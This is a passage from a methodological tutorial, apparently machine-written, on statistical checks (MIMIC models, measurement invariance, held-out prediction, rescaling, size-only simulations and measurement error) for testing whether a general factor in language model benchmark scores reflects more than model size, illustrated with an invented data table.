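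### Step 5: add size to the factor model

Steps 1 to 4 treat size separately from the factor model. The multiple indicators, multiple causes (MIMIC) model that Kearns fitted includes both. With direct paths from size to the tests added, and s for log size, the equations for test j are

f = w·s + z

x_j = λ_j·f + d_j·s + e_j

As before, w is the effect of size on the factor and z is the rest of the factor. The test's loading is λ_j, and the new term, d_j, is its direct path. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, call the version without direct paths latent regression and use the name MIMIC only for the version with them.

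The first step is to fit the model with every d_j at zero and check the variance of z. If that variance is close to zero, size predicts almost all of the variation in the factor. In the invented table, size accounts for 78% of the variation once the model allows for noise in the tests, and differences between the families account for the other 22%.

The next step is to free the direct paths from size to each test, one at a time. A positive path means that larger models do better on that test than their factor scores predict. Several large paths would show that the factor is a poor summary of how size affects test scores.

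The analyst cannot estimate all the paths at once, because adding any number c to w and subtracting λ_j·c from each d_j leaves every prediction unchanged (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*). Suppose all the loadings are 0.8, w is 0.5 and there are no direct paths. Size then has an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on every test, through the factor. A model with w = 0 and every d_j = 0.4 fits equally well, although in that model size is unrelated to the factor.

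To choose between such versions, analysts usually name some "anchor" tests that they assume have no direct path. A wrong anchor can make good tests look biased. Chen and colleagues instead choose the version in which the direct paths have the smallest total, ignoring their signs. In their example, ten test items have loadings of 1, and two of them have direct paths of 1, for a total of 2. Moving those effects into the factor would give the other eight items paths of −1, for a total of 8, so their method chooses the first version. With equal loadings, the method is correct whenever more than half of the items have no direct path.

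Assuming that size directly affects only a few scores is sensible for an exam with a few unfair questions, but here it presupposes the answer. If size raised every score in proportion to its loading on the factor, without any general ability, the method would find no direct paths and attribute the whole effect to the factor. Step 5 can find tests that depend on size in an unusual way, but it can't show that the factor is an ability.

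### Does the factor mean the same thing at every size?

A direct path is one violation of measurement invariance, the requirement that tests measure the same thing in different groups. *Position* (2025), an argument against giving AI models tests designed for people, quotes a 1993 definition under which respondents with the same true level of a trait must have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group.

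To check this for size, divide the models into small, medium and large, and fit a factor model to all three groups. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

| Level | What must be equal in all groups | How language models could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests load on which factors | Coding belongs to the general factor in small models but forms its own factor in large ones |
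| Metric | The loadings as well | Small models all guess on a hard test, so its loading is near zero for them |
| Scalar | The intercepts too (the expected score of a model with an average factor score) | Large models do better at trivia than small models with the same factor score |

The analyst adds these constraints in turn and checks whether the fit gets clearly worse. If scalar invariance fails, small and large models can't be compared fairly on the factor. When the relevant groups are unknown, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* suggests instead using mixture factor models, which look for groups in the data.

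Dividing models into three groups also ignores differences in size within each group. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) uses moderated nonlinear factor analysis, which avoids this. The method lets one item's loading and intercept change gradually with an outside variable, while the other items serve as anchors, and tests each item in turn. In the paper's data, the outside variable, earlier mathematics achievement, barely affected the loadings of two questions about identity but shifted their intercepts by −0.12 and 0.10 standard deviations. With only two questions, the analysis could show that they differed from each other but not which one caused the difference. An analyst with two benchmarks per factor would have the same difficulty.

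A factor can pass these checks and still be a proxy for size. In World A, the tests have only size in common, yet their loadings and intercepts are the same for small and large models.

### Step 6: predict a test that the factor has not seen

Predict the scores on a test left out of the factor analysis, first from size, then from the factor, then from both. A factor that contained only size and noise would predict worse than size itself, and would add nothing to it. These are the results for the trivia test:

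| Predictors | Variance in trivia scores explained |
|---|---|
| Size | 61% |
| Factor | 73% |
| Size and factor | 74% |
| Size and family | 78% |

The factor predicts performance on trivia better than size does, and adding size to the factor improves the prediction by only one percentage point, so the factor isn't just a noisy copy of size. But size and model family together predict trivia performance better still, and adding the factor to them would not improve the prediction.

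We calculated these figures on the same eight models used to fit the regressions, which makes every method look more accurate than it is. A real analysis should leave the models being predicted out of the fit, preferably as whole families. This test is harder for the factor but also fairer, since a family average can't help predict models from a family that isn't in the data yet. The new test should also have a different format from the others. Otherwise, skill at multiple-choice questions could look like a general ability.

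### Step 7: change the scale of the scores

One test is to repeat the factor analysis with raw scores, with scores straightened by the logarithmic transformation, and with ranks. If a second or third factor disappears when the scale changes, it may have appeared only because the scores are curved functions of size. Ranks are especially convenient because they don't require a guessing rate. In the earlier example of four tests of unequal difficulty, every score rose steadily with size, so the rank correlations are all 1 and only one component remains.

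The transformed scale exaggerates small differences near the floor and the ceiling. Ranks treat a gap of 0.1 points the same as a gap of 10, so they are mostly noise on a test where most models are guessing. A factor that appears on only one scale therefore needs further evidence, but its absence on another doesn't prove that it was an artefact.

A test should change only one thing at a time. Kearns said that adding size exposed his dominant factor as illusory, but that factor had already split when he transformed the scores without adding size.

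### Step 8: simulate a world with only size

Parallel analysis is too easy a test here, because any effect of size will beat random data. A better comparison uses simulated data in which the tests share size and nothing else:

1. Take the real list of parameter counts and the curve fitted to each test in step 2.
2. Give each model the score that the curve predicts for its size.
3. Add random noise to each test separately, with the same variance as that test's residuals, and keep the scores between 0% and 100%.
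4. Run the original factor analysis on the simulated scores.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and record the number of factors, the first component's share of the variance and its R² with size.

If the real results fall well inside the simulated range, size is enough to explain them. In the invented table, tests that shared only size would correlate at about 0.63, and the first component would explain about 76% of the variance instead of 88%. With eight models, the simulated percentages would vary a good deal, so that gap alone would not be convincing evidence that the tests share something besides size.

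A second simulation should add a random effect for each family that raises or lowers all of that family's scores together. If this reproduces the factor found in the real data, size and family are enough to explain it. But this would not rule out an underlying ability, because an ability that depended entirely on size and family would produce the same scores.

### When the parameter counts are guesses

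All of these steps assume that the recorded sizes are correct. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show the effect of an inaccurately measured control variable with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant.

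A larger sample makes this mistake more likely, because even a small leftover correlation becomes significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations with 3,000 cases, a test that should have had a false positive rate of 5% had a rate of 16%, even though the measurements had a respectable reliability of 0.8. At a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 48%. More accurate parameter counts should reduce the bias. Westfall and Yarkoni did find that errors were most common when reliability was moderate, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* shows that this pattern is an artefact.

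Analysts can allow for random errors in size. If the recorded log sizes have a reliability of α, the partial correlation between tests x and y becomes

(r_xy − r_xs·r_ys/α) / √((1 − r_xs²/α)(1 − r_ys²/α))

Since α is usually unknown, it helps to calculate how low it would have to be for the result to disappear. In the invented table, the correlation of 0.50 from step 2 would fall to zero at a reliability of 0.78, where recorded and true sizes correlate at 0.88. Reliability that low is implausible for models with published sizes, but quite possible if the sizes are guesses. The formula doesn't help if someone guessed the sizes from the models' performance, because those errors aren't random.

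### What a paper should report

A paper that names a latent ability should publish a table of every model's scores and parameter count, and say whether each count is official or estimated. For mixture-of-experts models, the table should give both the total and active counts. It should also list each model's family, base model, release date, reasoning setting and, if known, number of training tokens. Other researchers can then run all the steps themselves.

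Researchers should report the range and standard deviation of log size, the number of separate base models, and the correlations between tests before and after removing size. They should also report the shape of the curve, how they treated scores below the guessing rate, and whether they used size to estimate the factor scores. The factor's slope and R² against log size are more useful together than either is alone. Researchers should give the share of variance the factor explains for all the models, again with size held constant, and again with both size and family held constant. They should calculate confidence intervals by treating related models as a group.

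The name of the factor should depend on these results. If the correlations vanish once size is held constant, "size factor" is the safest name. If they vanish only when family is held constant too, researchers can report that some developers' models do better on all the tests at a given size. For a name such as "comprehension", the correlations should remain when size and family are both held constant, and the factor should predict new reading tests better than it predicts new tests of arithmetic or coding.
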